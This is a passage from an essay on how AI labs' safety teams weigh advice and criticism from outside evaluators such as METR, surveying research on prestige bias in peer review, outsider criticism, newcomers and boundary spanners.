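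In a notorious study, Peters and Ceci took 12 published articles by researchers at prestigious institutions and resubmitted them to the same journals under invented names and obscure, invented affiliations. The journals caught three and rejected eight of the other nine, often citing serious flaws in method. The study had no comparison group that kept the original names, so it's hard to know how many of those rejections were due to the obscure affiliations and how many to the general unreliability of reviewing. *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review* notes that representative controlled experiments are rare in this field and can reach incompatible conclusions.

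AI researchers also seem to judge work partly by its authors' prestige. *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* (2021) examines 5,027 submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading AI conference that began hiding authors' names from reviewers in 2018. After the change, the most prestigious authors' scores fell significantly. Papers that reviewers rejected before the change also later received more citations than those they rejected after it, so seeing the names may have led reviewers to reject good work. This evidence is weaker than an experiment would provide, because it compares earlier years with later ones in a field that was changing fast.

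The largest effect comes from an experiment on personal fame. In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) had a finance journal invite more than 3,300 people to review a real paper by Vernon Smith, a 2002 Nobel laureate in economics with about 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher with 42. The main comparison uses 313 reports from people who accepted an invitation that named no author and then received the manuscript with Smith's name, Inoua's name or neither.

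| Name on the manuscript | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65% | 10% |
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Smith | 23% | 59% |

All the reviewers read the same paper, but those who saw Smith's name agreed more that the data supported the conclusions, which they could have checked from the manuscript. They probably weren't trying to please him, because the reports were anonymous. The paper got worse reviews with Inoua's name on it than with no name, which suggests that an obscure adviser's advice may get less weight than anonymous advice.

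However, both authors worked at the same institute, so the experiment didn't directly test the effect of affiliation. It also used only one paper, and the gap between a Nobel laureate and a novice is much wider than the gap between most people who might advise a safety team. Unlike the reviewers, a safety team usually has its own estimate already, which it would have to abandon to follow the advice.

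### What a safety team can check

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that the team can't easily judge the advice. It can often check a reported security flaw with a quick test, so an affiliation might affect how soon someone runs the test but matters little afterwards.

A forecast that the next model will be able to automate a month of research can't be tested this way, at least until the model exists. There may never be such a test for the view that a 10% chance of serious misuse is too high to release a model, or for many recommendations about whether an evaluation is thorough enough. This is the kind of advice most likely to delay a product, and judging it is like judging the overall merit of a paper, on which WSDM's reviewers agreed poorly with one another.

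The ratings of Smith's paper suggest that people don't always check the claims they could check. A safety team with a release due on Friday may ask who ran an analysis instead of repeating it. So the third step holds for judgement calls and also for technical claims that the team doesn't have time to verify.

A safety team that can't check a researcher's advice won't necessarily rely on a prestigious affiliation instead. The sociologist Mark Granovetter (2005) argued that when information is subtle and hard to verify, people distrust impersonal sources and turn to people they know. A team that can't evaluate a forecast might therefore trust a colleague of three years over a renowned stranger, which would favour insiders.

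Nobel committees are a rare case of experts weighing other experts' advice about something hard to verify. *Effects of homophily and academic reputation in the nomination and selection* reports that candidates nominated by former laureates were far more likely to win, and concludes that the committees treated laureates' opinions as more accurate. Laureates may in fact nominate better candidates. Many are also familiar to the committees, so the pattern fits Granovetter's account as well as it fits the status signal.

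Telling staff to ignore names might not stop a lab from relying on them too much. In *Intentionally "Biased"*, Dietvorst and Simonsohn gave people information they were supposed to disregard. Most participants in the first two studies said they wanted to use it, and in the third, those who did want to use it accounted for its whole effect. A lab would have to persuade an engineer who believes an evaluator's name is informative that it isn't.

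Withholding the name until the team has formed an opinion might work better. At WSDM, the blind reviewers learned who the authors were before the final discussion. They then changed 41 scores, while reviewers who had known all along changed 32, but the difference wasn't significant. The evidence is weak because there were so few changes, but a lab could easily try this with written recommendations. It would be much harder with an evaluator who is in the room.

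### Why managers sometimes prefer outsiders

Being an outsider can make people value someone's ideas more, even without a prestigious affiliation, although people sometimes reject ideas because they come from outside. In *Valuing Internal vs. External Knowledge*, Menon and Pfeffer (2003) described two companies that took more interest in what outsiders knew than in the same kind of knowledge inside the company.

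Fresh Choice, an American chain of salad buffets, admired a small competitor called Zoopa. It copied elements of Zoopa's restaurant design and borrowed heavily from its staff training. In 1997 it bought the company, which gave it access to everything else Zoopa knew, and then largely lost interest. Executives who had called Zoopa's people bright and creative began to complain about waste and poor operations. Fresh Choice pressed Zoopa to cut costs and passed on many more recipes than it took. Within three months, all three general managers who had come over with Zoopa were gone.

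Things happened in the opposite order at Xerox. Scientists at its research centre in Palo Alto spent several years on Documents.com, which offered printing, translation and other document services over the web. Managers hesitated, and one called it an "ugly baby". By 1999 the project had lost its funding. When a start-up called Impresse launched something similar, Xerox sent two managers to look into partnering with it or buying it.

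The two cases together help rule out some explanations. Fresh Choice might have ignored Zoopa because mergers are disruptive or because it had already learned what it wanted, but neither reason applies to Xerox. However, Xerox's managers had new evidence by the time Impresse appeared, since investors were backing the idea. One of the Palo Alto scientists admitted that three years earlier it hadn't been clear that the idea was right. Some of the enthusiasm for Impresse may have been a sensible response to the new evidence and had little to do with Impresse being an outsider.

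Menon and Pfeffer attribute the preference to two causes. The first is status. Managers who adopt a colleague's idea help a rival for promotion, while managers who learn from another company look alert. To test this, the researchers asked 110 business students to evaluate two hotel managers with similar results. One had copied a service from another hotel in the same chain, and the other had copied it from a competitor. The students gave the first manager an average bonus of $42.31 and the second $57.10, and they rated the second as more competent and creative. If real employers think like this, adopting ideas from outside the company helps a manager's career.

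The second cause is scarcity. Outside knowledge is harder to get, which can make it seem more valuable. People also see a colleague's idea while it is half finished, along with the mistakes that led to it, but they usually see an outsider's idea as a finished product. A Xerox executive who knew the Palo Alto scientists well, and had watched them "dream wild things", called the result a paradox: "you choose the people you know less about".

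A survey of 42 experienced managers found a milder preference for learning from outside. On a five-point scale, they rated its importance 4.3 on average, compared with 3.9 for learning from inside. But the outside category included learning from customers, which few managers would call unimportant, so the survey doesn't directly compare colleagues with outside experts.

Later experiments supported the status explanation. *Tainted Knowledge vs. Tempting Knowledge* (Menon, Thompson and Choi, 2006) compared reactions to good ideas from rivals in the same organisation and rivals at a competitor. In the first of three studies, the more threatening a rival was, the more people avoided the rival's knowledge if the rival was internal, and the more they pursued it if the rival was external. In the second, people expected to lose more personal status by using an internal rival's idea, and so valued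 it less. In the third, both patterns weakened after self-affirmation, in which people bolster their sense of their own worth. Scarcity alone wouldn't explain that effect.

### The adviser at the next desk

When Fresh Choice bought Zoopa, Zoopa's managers lost both advantages at once. They became rivals for jobs inside the company, and their new colleagues could see how they worked. Only the second change applies to an embedded evaluator. METR's researchers sit near the host's engineers for a few weeks, but they don't compete with them for promotions or bonuses.

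Taking an outside evaluator's advice should therefore still threaten an engineer's status less than taking a colleague's, even when the evaluator works inside the lab. The engineer can adopt the evaluator's fix without helping a rival, and might get some credit for listening. This is less true of a visiting fellow who hopes to be hired, since the team may see the fellow as a future competitor. Being an outsider also may not help when the evaluator finds that the engineer's own monitor doesn't work. Menon and her colleagues studied the threat of borrowing someone's good idea, but criticism can threaten a person's standing even when the critic wants nothing from the company.

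The appeal of a rival's knowledge applies less well to AI labs and outside evaluators. Fresh Choice studied Zoopa, and Xerox studied Impresse, partly because they feared losing customers to these rivals. METR doesn't sell a competing model, so labs don't have that reason to study its work. A researcher who recently left another AI company might benefit from a lab's interest in its rivals, but most evaluators wouldn't.

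The effect of scarcity probably fades fastest. Within days, the team will have seen the evaluator ask basic questions, follow a false lead and misread some internal code. If the executive at Xerox was right, this will make the evaluator seem more ordinary. Short visits may preserve some of the effect, since six days spread over three trips give the team less time to get used to the evaluator than Apollo's four months at OpenAI did.

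Familiarity with an adviser also gives the team better evidence of competence than an employer's name does. In the earlier example, a perfect answer was three times as likely to come from a good adviser as from a poor one. Suppose that a respected affiliation leads the team to put the chance that an adviser is good at 80%, against 50% for someone with no known affiliation. After three perfect answers from each, the chances are about 99% and 96%, so the gap has shrunk from 30 percentage points to 3. If each adviser's first answer had instead been 4 points off, the affiliation would have helped very little, because the team should then put the chances at about 1% and 0.2% and think both advisers almost certainly poor.

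Real teams may update more slowly. Kilduff and Krackhardt found their effect among people in the same organisation, who could presumably see some of each other's work but were still influenced by whom they thought a person knew. The calculation also assumes that the team can tell whether advice was right. An evaluator who finds holes in a monitor builds up a record quickly, but one who mostly advises on thresholds and forecasts could work alongside the team for four months without anyone learning whether they were right.

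The executives and directors who decide on a release may never gain this familiarity, since they may know the adviser only as a name on a memo. They still have little contact with the adviser and see only the finished work. METR's name could therefore still influence a board well after the engineers have stopped thinking about it.

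## Whether the adviser counts as a member

Membership here means how far the people on a team regard someone as one of them. A team can work beside an evaluator for a month and come to respect their skill without seeing them as a member. Membership also doesn't always match the employment contract. A contractor who has shared the team's office for a year and fixed its bugs can seem like a colleague, although another firm pays their salary. Someone who left METR last week for a permanent job at the lab is on staff, but their new colleagues may still think of them as "the person from METR".

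In *Internal change agents*, Randall, Burnes and Dawson (2019) studied employees whose job is to get their colleagues to work differently. Citing earlier research by Wright, they describe such people as feeling like insiders and outsiders at once. These employees are unsure of their place in the hierarchy, whether the group accepts their expertise, whom they answer to, and whether they are still a friend. Most embedded evaluators would look like outsiders in hierarchy and accountability. The group could accept their expertise from the first day, but most visits are too short for friendships to form.

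*On the Perception of Newcomers* (Cimino and Delton, 2010) reports three experiments which found that people sort the members of a group by how long they have belonged and treat newcomers as a category. Colleagues may therefore respond to a new employee mainly as a newcomer, even though the employee is also a member.

### The same criticism from inside and outside

Groups tend to take criticism worse from outsiders than from their own members, even when the criticism is the same. Psychologists call this the intergroup sensitivity effect. Hornsey, Oppes and Svensson (2002), in *It's OK if we say it, but you can't*, had Australians read positive or negative remarks about Australia, attributed to either an Australian or a foreigner. Readers tolerated the Australian's criticism surprisingly well but became defensive when a foreigner made it. The researchers saw the same pattern when university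 students read comments about students. In a further experiment, they traced the difference to how legitimate and constructive the criticism seemed.

In *The intergroup sensitivity effect in mergers and acquisitions*, Liang, Ullrich and colleagues (2021) studied criticism of a workplace, which is closer to criticism of a monitoring system than criticism of a country is. They asked 452 participants to imagine having worked for five years at Sun Group, a large retailer that had just bought a small company, Moon Group, and moved some of Moon's staff into the office. A colleague named Alex complained that the workplace had a bad atmosphere and that its leadership and physical environment could be better. Half of the participants read that Alex came from Sun, and the other half read that Alex came from Moon.

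Both versions of Alex contractually worked for the same merged business, and participants mostly accepted this. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated how much Alex belonged to their organisation at 4.50 when Alex came from Sun and 4.15 when Alex came from Moon, a much smaller difference than in their reactions to the complaint.

| Average rating (1 to 5) | Alex from Sun | Alex from Moon | Difference in standard deviations |
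|---|---|---|---|
| Negative reaction to the criticism | 2.71 | 3.49 | 0.71 |
| Criticism seemed legitimate | 3.66 | 2.90 | 0.78 |
| Alex seemed to care about the group | 3.55 | 2.82 | 0.69 |
| Criticism seemed constructive | 3.26 | 2.72 | 0.46 |

A difference of 0.71 standard deviations is fairly large for this kind of research. A randomly chosen participant who had heard from Moon's Alex would have reacted more negatively than a randomly chosen participant from the other group about 69% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. In a second experiment with 587 people, the difference fell to 0.28 standard deviations, or about 58%.

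The second experiment was meant to test whether giving people a reason to learn from the newcomers would help. In one version, Sun's chief executive announced that the company would have a great future if staff were open to Moon's fresh perspectives. In the other, Sun had bought Moon for its access to foreign markets. The appeal to openness made no measurable difference to how people took the criticism. This is only weak evidence that a chief executive's public welcome won't get evaluators a fair hearing, because the announcement barely changed how much people thought they could learn from Moon.

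Both versions of the second experiment credited Moon with valuable strengths, while the first had said only that Moon was small, which could be why the effect shrank. If so, a strong reputation might soften the reaction to an outsider's criticism, in addition to signalling skill. But Liang and colleagues didn't randomly assign people between the two experiments, so other differences between the samples may explain the change.

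The two versions of Alex also used slightly different words. The one from Sun criticised "our workplace" and the one from Moon "your workplace", a difference that Liang and colleagues took from the 2002 experiments. People do talk this way, but the pronoun may account for part of the apparent effect of affiliation. This matters in practice because an evaluator can choose the pronouns in a memo more easily than they can change employer.

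The participants were online workers reacting to an imaginary company, and Liang and colleagues had left out an earlier experiment in which many people failed the comprehension checks and the effect wasn't significant. Other work in the field has similar problems. In *Disentangling the intergroup sensitivity effect*, Thürmer and McCrea (2021) judged that most of the classic experiments had too few participants and relied on ratings that had no consequences for the people giving them. In their own large, preregistered experiment, they found the effect again, in people's behaviour as well as their ratings. The effect therefore looks real, although its size is uncertain.

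These experiments mostly recorded whether people found criticism irritating, insulting or unfair. None measured how much weight people gave to advice, and an engineer can feel insulted by a bug report and still fix the bug. The ratings are probably a better guide to how a team responds when it has some freedom to decline advice.

### Motive counts for more than experience

Spending more time at a lab may not make its staff more receptive to an outside evaluator's criticism. Hornsey varied how long a foreign critic of Australia had lived there. According to the University of Queensland's *Its ok if we say it no one else can* (2004), foreigners who had lived and worked in Australia for several years met as much defensiveness as those who had never visited. This suggests that listeners discount outsiders not only because outsiders know less about the group.

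Hornsey attributed the reaction to suspicion about the critic's motives. Australians judged some critics more kindly because they thought those critics meant to be constructive, not because they thought them more experienced. Inexperience could still count against a critic from inside the group. Perhaps people expect a fellow member to know the country but have already decided that a foreigner's knowledge is irrelevant.

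The participants in Liang and colleagues' experiments reacted similarly. They thought that the Alex from Moon cared less about their company, and those who thought so also tended to react more negatively. Perceptions of Alex's right to comment followed the same pattern in both experiments, but whether the comments seemed constructive was clearly linked to participants' reactions only in the first. Liang and colleagues caution that this kind of analysis can't establish the order of events. Someone annoyed by a complaint may decide afterwards that the person making it doesn't care.

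The earlier benchmark has separate terms for experience and motive. Suppose the team's errors and the adviser's errors each have a variance of 4, and doubts about the adviser's motives add another 4. The best weight is 0.33. If long experience halves the adviser's variance, the weight rises to 0.40. If the doubts disappear and the adviser's skill stays the same, it rises to 0.50. An outsider who faces this kind of suspicion would gain more by removing it than by becoming more expert. However, the benchmark still gives some credit for experience, unlike the Australians, who gave none.

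People don't object to outsiders as such. Liang and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Adelman and Verkuyten, whose participants thought better of outside critics than of fellow members when the criticism was aimed at the outsiders' own group. This helps to reconcile the effect with the enthusiasm managers at Xerox and Fresh Choice showed for other companies' ideas, because nobody from the other companies had told the managers what was wrong with their own company.

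Another explanation is that people object more to an outside critic's bad manners than to the critic's motives. Thürmer and McCrea also asked people to judge criticism of a group they didn't belong to. These people had no pride at stake, but they objected to outside critics even more strongly than people did when their own group was criticised. Thürmer and McCrea had predicted the opposite, and they concluded that the results favoured a general norm against criticising other people's groups.

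If people resist outsiders' criticism mainly because of a norm against it, embedded evaluators are in a better position than the foreigners in Hornsey's scripts, because the lab has asked them to criticise. But executives usually make that request, and the engineers whose monitor is under review may not have agreed to it. Staff on a neighbouring team might side with those engineers without having read the evaluator's findings. Letting the team under review choose some of the questions would probably help.

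Researchers have also looked for ways to make outside criticism easier to accept. Of those that Liang and colleagues review, some worked:

- describing specific behaviour instead of giving the group a general label
- praising another aspect of the group along with the criticism
- admitting to a similar problem in the critic's own group
- speaking as part of an identity that the critic and the group share

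An evaluator could do all of these without weakening a finding. "The monitor missed 14 of 50 test attacks" is more specific than "the monitoring is careless". The evaluator could also add that their own organisation's monitor had once missed the same kind of attack.

Aiming the criticism at only some members of the group didn't help, nor did affirming the group's identity beforehand. In the research on rivals' ideas, by contrast, affirming people's sense of their own worth did reduce their resistance. More surprisingly, strong arguments didn't narrow the gap between inside and outside critics. Such arguments may still persuade people, but an outside evaluator shouldn't expect them to remove the disadvantage of being an outsider.

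Reacting against outside criticism can slow a group's work as well as lead it to ignore advice. Liang and colleagues cite research by Thürmer and colleagues in which people who received outside criticism spent effort arguing against it, and their group got less done. A safety team could lose days writing a rebuttal when it could have run the evaluator's test.

### New employees are outsiders too

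Hornsey and other colleagues later tested the same idea in a hospital. According to PsyBlog's *How Newcomers Can Influence Established Groups*, they showed 187 health professionals identical criticisms of the hospital. Some participants believed the critic had worked there for 18 years, and others believed the critic had arrived three weeks earlier. Those who believed the critic was a newcomer agreed less with the suggestions, thought the criticism less constructive and reacted to it more negatively.

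Both critics were employees, so employment status can't explain the difference. Liang and colleagues report that it depended on how attached the critic seemed to the hospital. Staff assumed that someone who had stayed for 18 years cared about the place, but they weren't sure about someone who had just come. They might also have reasoned that a newcomer knew less about the hospital, which would often have been true.

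An 18-year veteran has worked in one place for longer than OpenAI has existed, and the experiment included nobody between that veteran and a newcomer. Its results therefore can't show whether a newcomer at a lab would be at a disadvantage for six months or six years.

In a second experiment, the researchers looked for a way to reduce the resistance to newcomers' criticism. They showed 217 members of an online gaming community criticism of their favourite game. The critic was either a newcomer or an old-timer, and he either embraced or distanced himself from another group he had once belonged to. Newcomers again got a worse reception, but people found their criticism more legitimate if they distanced themselves from the old group, and this helped old-timers too.

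On this evidence, a researcher who moves from METR to a lab would do better not to begin every suggestion with "At METR, we used to". But PsyBlog warns that criticising one's old group can look disloyal. New colleagues may wonder what the researcher will say about them after moving again.

People can become newcomers very quickly. Sydney Phlegar, Kareena del Rosario, Oana Dumitru and Tessa West formed 370 online teams to choose the best of four applicants for a pilot's job, according to a Silicon Canals account of their 2026 paper. Two people first chatted for five minutes about what makes a good pilot, while a third watched a nature video. The third person then joined them as the newcomer, and the team had ten minutes to decide. Everyone received the same notes, which made the best applicant look like the worst, but one person also had facts that showed that applicant's real strengths.

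When one of the original pair had the extra facts, 28.7% of teams chose the right applicant, compared with only 15% when the newcomer had them. In a pilot test, 75% of people who saw all the information by themselves preferred the right applicant, so teams mostly failed to use what one of their members knew.

The researchers also gave participants fake scores on a test of insight into people, placing them in either the 40th or the 80th percentile. Teams chose correctly 23.5% of the time when the person with the extra facts had the high score, and 16% when that person had the low one. The data were only just compatible with no effect, so the experiment leaves open how far a reputation for competence can make up for being new.

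This experiment is perhaps the most relevant of those on newcomers, because the team had to act on information it couldn't verify. However, it wasn't preregistered, and the teams worked together for only ten minutes, by typing, whereas an employee who isn't heard in a meeting can raise the point again the next day.

### When a group adopts a newcomer's better method

Engineers use the phrase "not invented here" for a team's habit of turning down good ideas because they came from elsewhere. The team may be attached to its own methods, or it may distrust whoever is proposing the change. The difference matters to a lab because a team that is proud of its monitor might resist a ten-year employee's criticism nearly as much as an outside evaluator's, and making the evaluator feel welcome wouldn't solve much.

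To study resistance to the person, researchers need a newcomer who can propose the same superior work method under different conditions. In *When and how groups utilize dissenting newcomer knowledge*, Kane and Rink (2016) trained 61 groups of three students to fold origami sailboats on a small production line. After three rounds, they replaced one member of each group with an actor, supposedly from another group, who knew a routine with fewer folds. Some groups learned that she was joining permanently, and others that she was joining temporarily. She then proposed the new routine using one of two scripts. In one, she said that "we" should use it, and in the other, she referred to herself as "I" and the group as "you".

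| The newcomer's position | Groups that adopted the routine when she said "we" | Groups that adopted it when she said "I" and "you" |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 69% | 31% |
| Temporary | 67% | 50% |

Changing a few pronouns was associated with more than twice the adoption rate for a permanent newcomer's routine. Kane and Rink argue that a group wants to know whether a permanent newcomer will fit in before it uses the newcomer's knowledge, but can concentrate on the task if the newcomer will soon leave. Their earlier experiment, in which 118 students imagined being in the group, supported this. Students who felt more accepting of a permanent newcomer were more willing to use the proposed routine, but acceptance made no difference for a temporary newcomer.

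The sailboat results are less conclusive than the table makes them look. Each cell contains only 14 to 16 groups, and "permanent" members stayed for just two four-minute rounds. The pronouns changed the adoption rate by 38 percentage points for permanent newcomers and 17 for temporary ones, but the difference between those two effects could easily be due to chance. With both pronoun conditions combined, groups adopted the routine from 17 of 29 temporary newcomers (59%) and 16 of 32 permanent ones (50%), which also isn't enough to show that temporary newcomers do better.

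Still, the results give reason to doubt that an evaluator must become part of the team to be useful to it. The students in the imagined groups accepted temporary newcomers less when the newcomers said "we" (3.09 on a seven-point scale) than when they said "I" and "you" (3.99), perhaps because "we" seemed presumptuous. In the sailboat groups, saying "we" did no visible harm, so the choice of pronoun probably matters little for an evaluator on a short visit.

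Anyone could also see that the sailboat routine took fewer folds, while the merits of much safety advice are harder to see. Kane had examined the effect of this visibility in an earlier experiment, *Unlocking Knowledge Transfer Potential* (2010), in which a member moved to another group and brought along a production routine. Groups adopted the routine more often if they shared a larger identity with the newcomer's old group, and this shared identity mattered more when the routine's merits were hard to see.

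For a lab, this suggests that membership, like a respected employer's name, should matter most for advice that the team can't easily check. A lab and an evaluator could try to build a shared identity around a common goal, such as preventing a catastrophe. To some extent they already have one, since many people at both would say they work on AI safety. But during an argument about a release date, an engineer may think of the two employers rather than the shared field.

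Kane and Rink also cite a review of 50 years of research, which concluded that groups seldom use what newcomers know. The exceptions included groups that had performed badly and groups that weren't very committed to their task. A safety team may be unusually receptive just after an incident, such as OpenAI's in July, though it may also be unusually defensive.

### Members who leave and come back

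Some researchers have worked for both a lab and an outside evaluator. A lab might lend a researcher to an evaluator for a few months, or rehire someone who had left to work for one. Their advice would probably carry more weight than a stranger's, since their colleagues at the lab already know them.

An experiment on groups that temporarily exchanged members gives some reason for doubt. Returning members had more unique ideas than those who had stayed, but their groups were less likely to use those ideas in a joint essay. Their colleagues saw them as highly involved but more argumentative, and thought their contributions less valuable. They also had less direct influence than before they left. The groups weren't necessarily unfair to them, since returning members may have become harder to work with, or their ideas may have been worse as well as more unusual.

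However, everyone in these groups, including the people who had never left, produced more unique ideas after the travellers came back. So a team can learn from someone without adopting any of their proposals. Silicon Canals describes a related finding from a 2009 experiment by Phillips, Liljenquist and Neale. Groups that received a newcomer from a different social group performed better than groups whose newcomer came from their own, although they were less confident and thought they had worked together less effectively. The improvement didn't come from the newcomers' ideas, so an adoption rate wouldn't measure this kind of influence.

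Randall and colleagues interviewed 18 employees in Britain and Australia, several of them in health services, whose jobs involved changing how others worked. These employees had a better experience of working between groups. They said their varied backgrounds gave them credibility with colleagues. They also said the role required careful politics and could last only for a limited time.

This seems to conflict with the experiments, in which having belonged elsewhere was mostly a disadvantage. The difference may be partly because Randall and colleagues chose people they already knew and asked them, but not their colleagues, about their credibility. People who had failed in the role would be less likely to be included. The jobs also differed from a critic's, because a change agent stays to help with the new arrangement, while an evaluator can report a problem and leave.

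### One memo from three people

Suppose a lab's safety team receives a memo recommending that it postpone a release for two weeks and repeat its monitoring tests with harder attacks. The sender could be an employee of ten years, a new hire who worked at METR until last month, or a METR evaluator on a three-week visit. The evidence is the same in each case, and the memo uses "the monitor" rather than "our monitor" or "your monitor", so the wording doesn't show whether the sender belongs to the lab.

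The ten-year employee's memo is likely to get the most charitable reading. Ten years is nearly as long as anyone can have worked at OpenAI, which began in December 2015, and colleagues will assume that someone who has stayed so long wants the company to do well. The delay may annoy them, but they are unlikely to question the author's motives. A long history can also count against the memo if the author has asked for a delay before every release, or if the head of monitoring sees the author as a rival.

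This advantage depends partly on who else reads the memo. In the experiments in *Keeping it in-house*, people felt more negatively about members who criticised the group in front of outsiders than about those who did so in private, and thought that criticism in front of outsiders did the group more damage. An employee who copies the memo to a regulator could lose much of the goodwill they have earned over ten years.

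The new hire most resembles the hospital critic who had been in the job for three weeks. Colleagues may think the hire doesn't yet know how things work or is still judging the lab by METR's standards. They also expect to work with the hire for years, so they have more reason to care whether the hire fits in. The hire would do well to say "we" in conversation. If the team doesn't act on the memo, the hire can raise it again at the next meeting, when colleagues may have a few less doubts.

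The evaluator has also been in the building for three weeks, but colleagues won't expect the evaluator to become one of them, so fitting in matters less. Criticism is also part of the job the lab invited the evaluator to do. But the foreigners in Hornsey's study gained nothing from years in Australia, so another three weeks at the lab might not help the evaluator much. Engineers who suspect that METR wants something to publish may think that is the reason for the requested delay. If they put off the decision until the visit ends, there may be nobody left on the team to argue for the delay.

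The evidence supports putting the ten-year employee first, at least for a recommendation that rests on judgement. It doesn't settle the order of the other two, because no experiment here compared a new employee with a visitor who had come to criticise. If the memo instead contained an attack that the team could rerun in five minutes, the team would probably treat the three authors much more alike.

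The new hire has the most room to change how colleagues see them. Playing down their years at METR may make them seem more like a member. But METR's name is also the team's best early evidence that the hire is competent, and people who still work there may be the hire's best source of news about what has gone wrong at other labs.

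## Ties across the boundary and the suspicion of divided loyalty

A new hire who stays in touch with former colleagues at METR may hear about a flaw in monitoring systems months before anyone else at the lab. The hire's manager might be glad of the warning but still wonder what METR learned in return. A suspicion of divided loyalty is the suspicion, correct or not, that an adviser serves another organisation's interests. It may not fade as the hire settles in, because the hire is still using the tie that causes it.

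### Boundary spanners and brokers

A boundary spanner is a member of one group who keeps regular working ties to people outside it. Tomek Korbak, who worked on safety at OpenAI, was one in the summer of 2026. By his own account, quoted in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026), he was the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident.

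A broker is a person who connects two parties with no direct tie to each other. Suppose an evaluator has tested monitoring systems at two labs whose monitoring teams never speak. If the evaluator warns the second team about a type of attack that the first team had missed, the evaluator acts as a broker.

Fleming and Waguespack (2007) point out in *Brokerage, Boundary Spanning, and Leadership in Open Innovation Communities* that an engineer who is the only link across a boundary is both a broker and a boundary spanner, while one of many engineers who work across it is only a boundary spanner. If 20 OpenAI engineers had talked to METR every day, Korbak would still have been a boundary spanner, but the two organisations would hardly have needed him to connect them.

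Researchers don't use the terms consistently. Kwon et al. (2020), in *Network Brokerage*, reviewed 170 studies partly because it was unclear how the scattered work on brokers fitted together. *Bridges, brokers and boundary spanners in collaborative networks* quotes a definition by Marsden that also covers people who connect parties that can reach each other but don't trust each other. This is closer to the position of a lab and its evaluators, who can already contact each other. Besides passing on information, which is the main task when connecting strangers, someone who connects parties that distrust each other has to be believed by both.

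### Who becomes a boundary spanner

In 1981, Tushman and Scanlan published two papers on how researchers get information from outside their own unit. According to McDaniel's summary in *Boundary Spanners As Organizational Communicators*, one paper defined boundary spanners by counting conversations. They had to be more than one standard deviation above the average for communication within their department and in the top fifth for communication outside it.

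Few people would pass both tests. If internal communication followed a normal distribution, about 16% would pass the first test. If internal and external communication were unrelated, about 3% would pass both. Someone who talks to outsiders all day but whom colleagues rarely consult would fail the first test.

Organisations need such people because each unit develops its own vocabulary and assumptions. For example, an evaluator and a lab engineer might both talk about a monitor's "coverage", but one means the share of the model's activity it checks and the other means the share of attacks it catches. A boundary spanner knows both usages and can translate.

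Tushman and Scanlan found that colleagues' view of a person's technical competence mattered more than rank in determining who became a boundary spanner. The people whom colleagues named as valuable sources of new ideas also tended to be boundary spanners. The definition partly guarantees this overlap, because a researcher whom colleagues ignored would have failed the test for internal communication, however good their outside contacts. The results therefore suggest that competent people can maintain outside ties and still have influence, but they can't show that the ties increase it.

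McDaniel also reviews a less positive account of the same role, which Adams gave in 1976. A person who deals with another organisation spends time away from their own and has to understand the other side's needs, beliefs and norms. Their own organisation may start to doubt their loyalty and want to watch them more closely. The other organisation still sees them as a representative of their employer, so it doesn't fully believe them.

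A liaison who argues that evaluators need more access can look to lab staff like the evaluators' advocate. When the same liaison tells the evaluators that a criticism of the lab is unfair, they may think the liaison is defending the company. A good liaison will probably have to say both things, and could be honest each time.

Suspicion of divided loyalty matters more because boundary spanners often can't pass on everything they learn. Aldrich and Herker, whose 1977 work McDaniel also describes, observed that when outside information is complex, boundary spanners draw inferences from it and report only the inferences. A liaison might tell the safety team that METR is unlikely to find a new test convincing, without relaying the ten conversations behind that judgement. The team then has to trust both the liaison's understanding and motives.

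### How colleagues and supervisors react

There is some evidence that outside contact helps a team trust its members' knowledge. In *Boundary Work and Transactive Memory Systems in Teams*, Yoon, Piercy and colleagues (2023) surveyed 212 full-time employees who split their time between several teams. The questions covered boundary spanning, such as seeking information or support outside the team, and how the team shared knowledge.

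More boundary spanning was associated with greater credibility (members' trust in one another's knowledge and skills), clearer specialisation and worse coordination. Credibility may be greater partly because experts elsewhere can confirm what a member brings back. If an engineer says a test is too easy and two outside groups agree, the claim no longer rests on the engineer's opinion alone.

Credibility here describes trust within the whole team. Yoon and colleagues didn't measure how much weight the team gave to the boundary spanner's recommendations. People in trusting teams may also feel freer to look outside, so the survey can't establish whether the trust or the outside contact came first. Activities that marked the team off from outsiders were also associated with higher credibility and better coordination. A lab that wants its staff to trust one another could therefore cite the survey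 as a reason to admit outside evaluators or to keep them out.

An employee's boss may be the person most likely to object to outside contact. IMD's *Why leaders should learn to value the boundary spanners* (2025) summarises two studies by Eric Quintane and three co-authors. In the first, they asked 302 full-time employees how often they sought advice outside their team and from their supervisor, and whether the supervisor undermined them, for example by criticising them in public, leaving them out of decisions or failing to support their careers.

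Employees who often sought outside advice without consulting their supervisor were more likely to report that the supervisor undermined them. The association was weaker for those who also consulted the supervisor. Some of them may have looked elsewhere because they already had a bad supervisor. The survey also didn't show why supervisors would react this way, so the researchers ran an experiment.

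In one experiment, 410 managers read about a fictional employee, with versions varying whether the employee sought advice from other teams and whether they consulted their supervisor. Managers felt more strongly that they were losing control of the team when the employee went to other teams without consulting the supervisor. They were also more likely to suspect disloyalty or political manoeuvring. Managers who had both reactions were especially likely to consider undermining the employee.

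The employee in these stories talked only to other teams, and the managers only predicted how they would react. A manager at an AI lab has an extra reason to worry when an employee talks to METR, because the conversation could reveal confidential information. The practical lesson probably still applies. Suppose a researcher tells the head of monitoring, "I asked METR, and they think our tests are too easy." The head might react better to the same advice if the researcher had first asked them what METR should look at.

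Not all go-betweens arouse suspicion. The review of bridges and brokers describes a study by Luo of Chinese and Taiwanese technology firms, in which people who connected others in advice networks seemed more trustworthy than those who didn't. Go-betweens have a reason to be honest, since they lose their position if either side stops believing them. Colleagues may also choose trustworthy people for the role in the first place. Luo also expected go-betweens to raise trust across the company, but the data didn't support that.

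### Why brokers had to turn up in person

Fleming and Waguespack compared brokers with boundary spanners at the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, following careers from 1986 to 2002 to see who became a leader. Members couldn't fire one another or give orders, so aspiring leaders had to persuade people.

Future leaders first made strong technical contributions. Connecting otherwise separate collaborators, or brokering, also raised a person's chances of leadership, but working across technical areas raised them much more. Brokers' chances depended heavily on whether they attended meetings in person, but attendance made no such difference to the benefit of working across technical areas. Brokers who also tried to work across areas were at a disadvantage.

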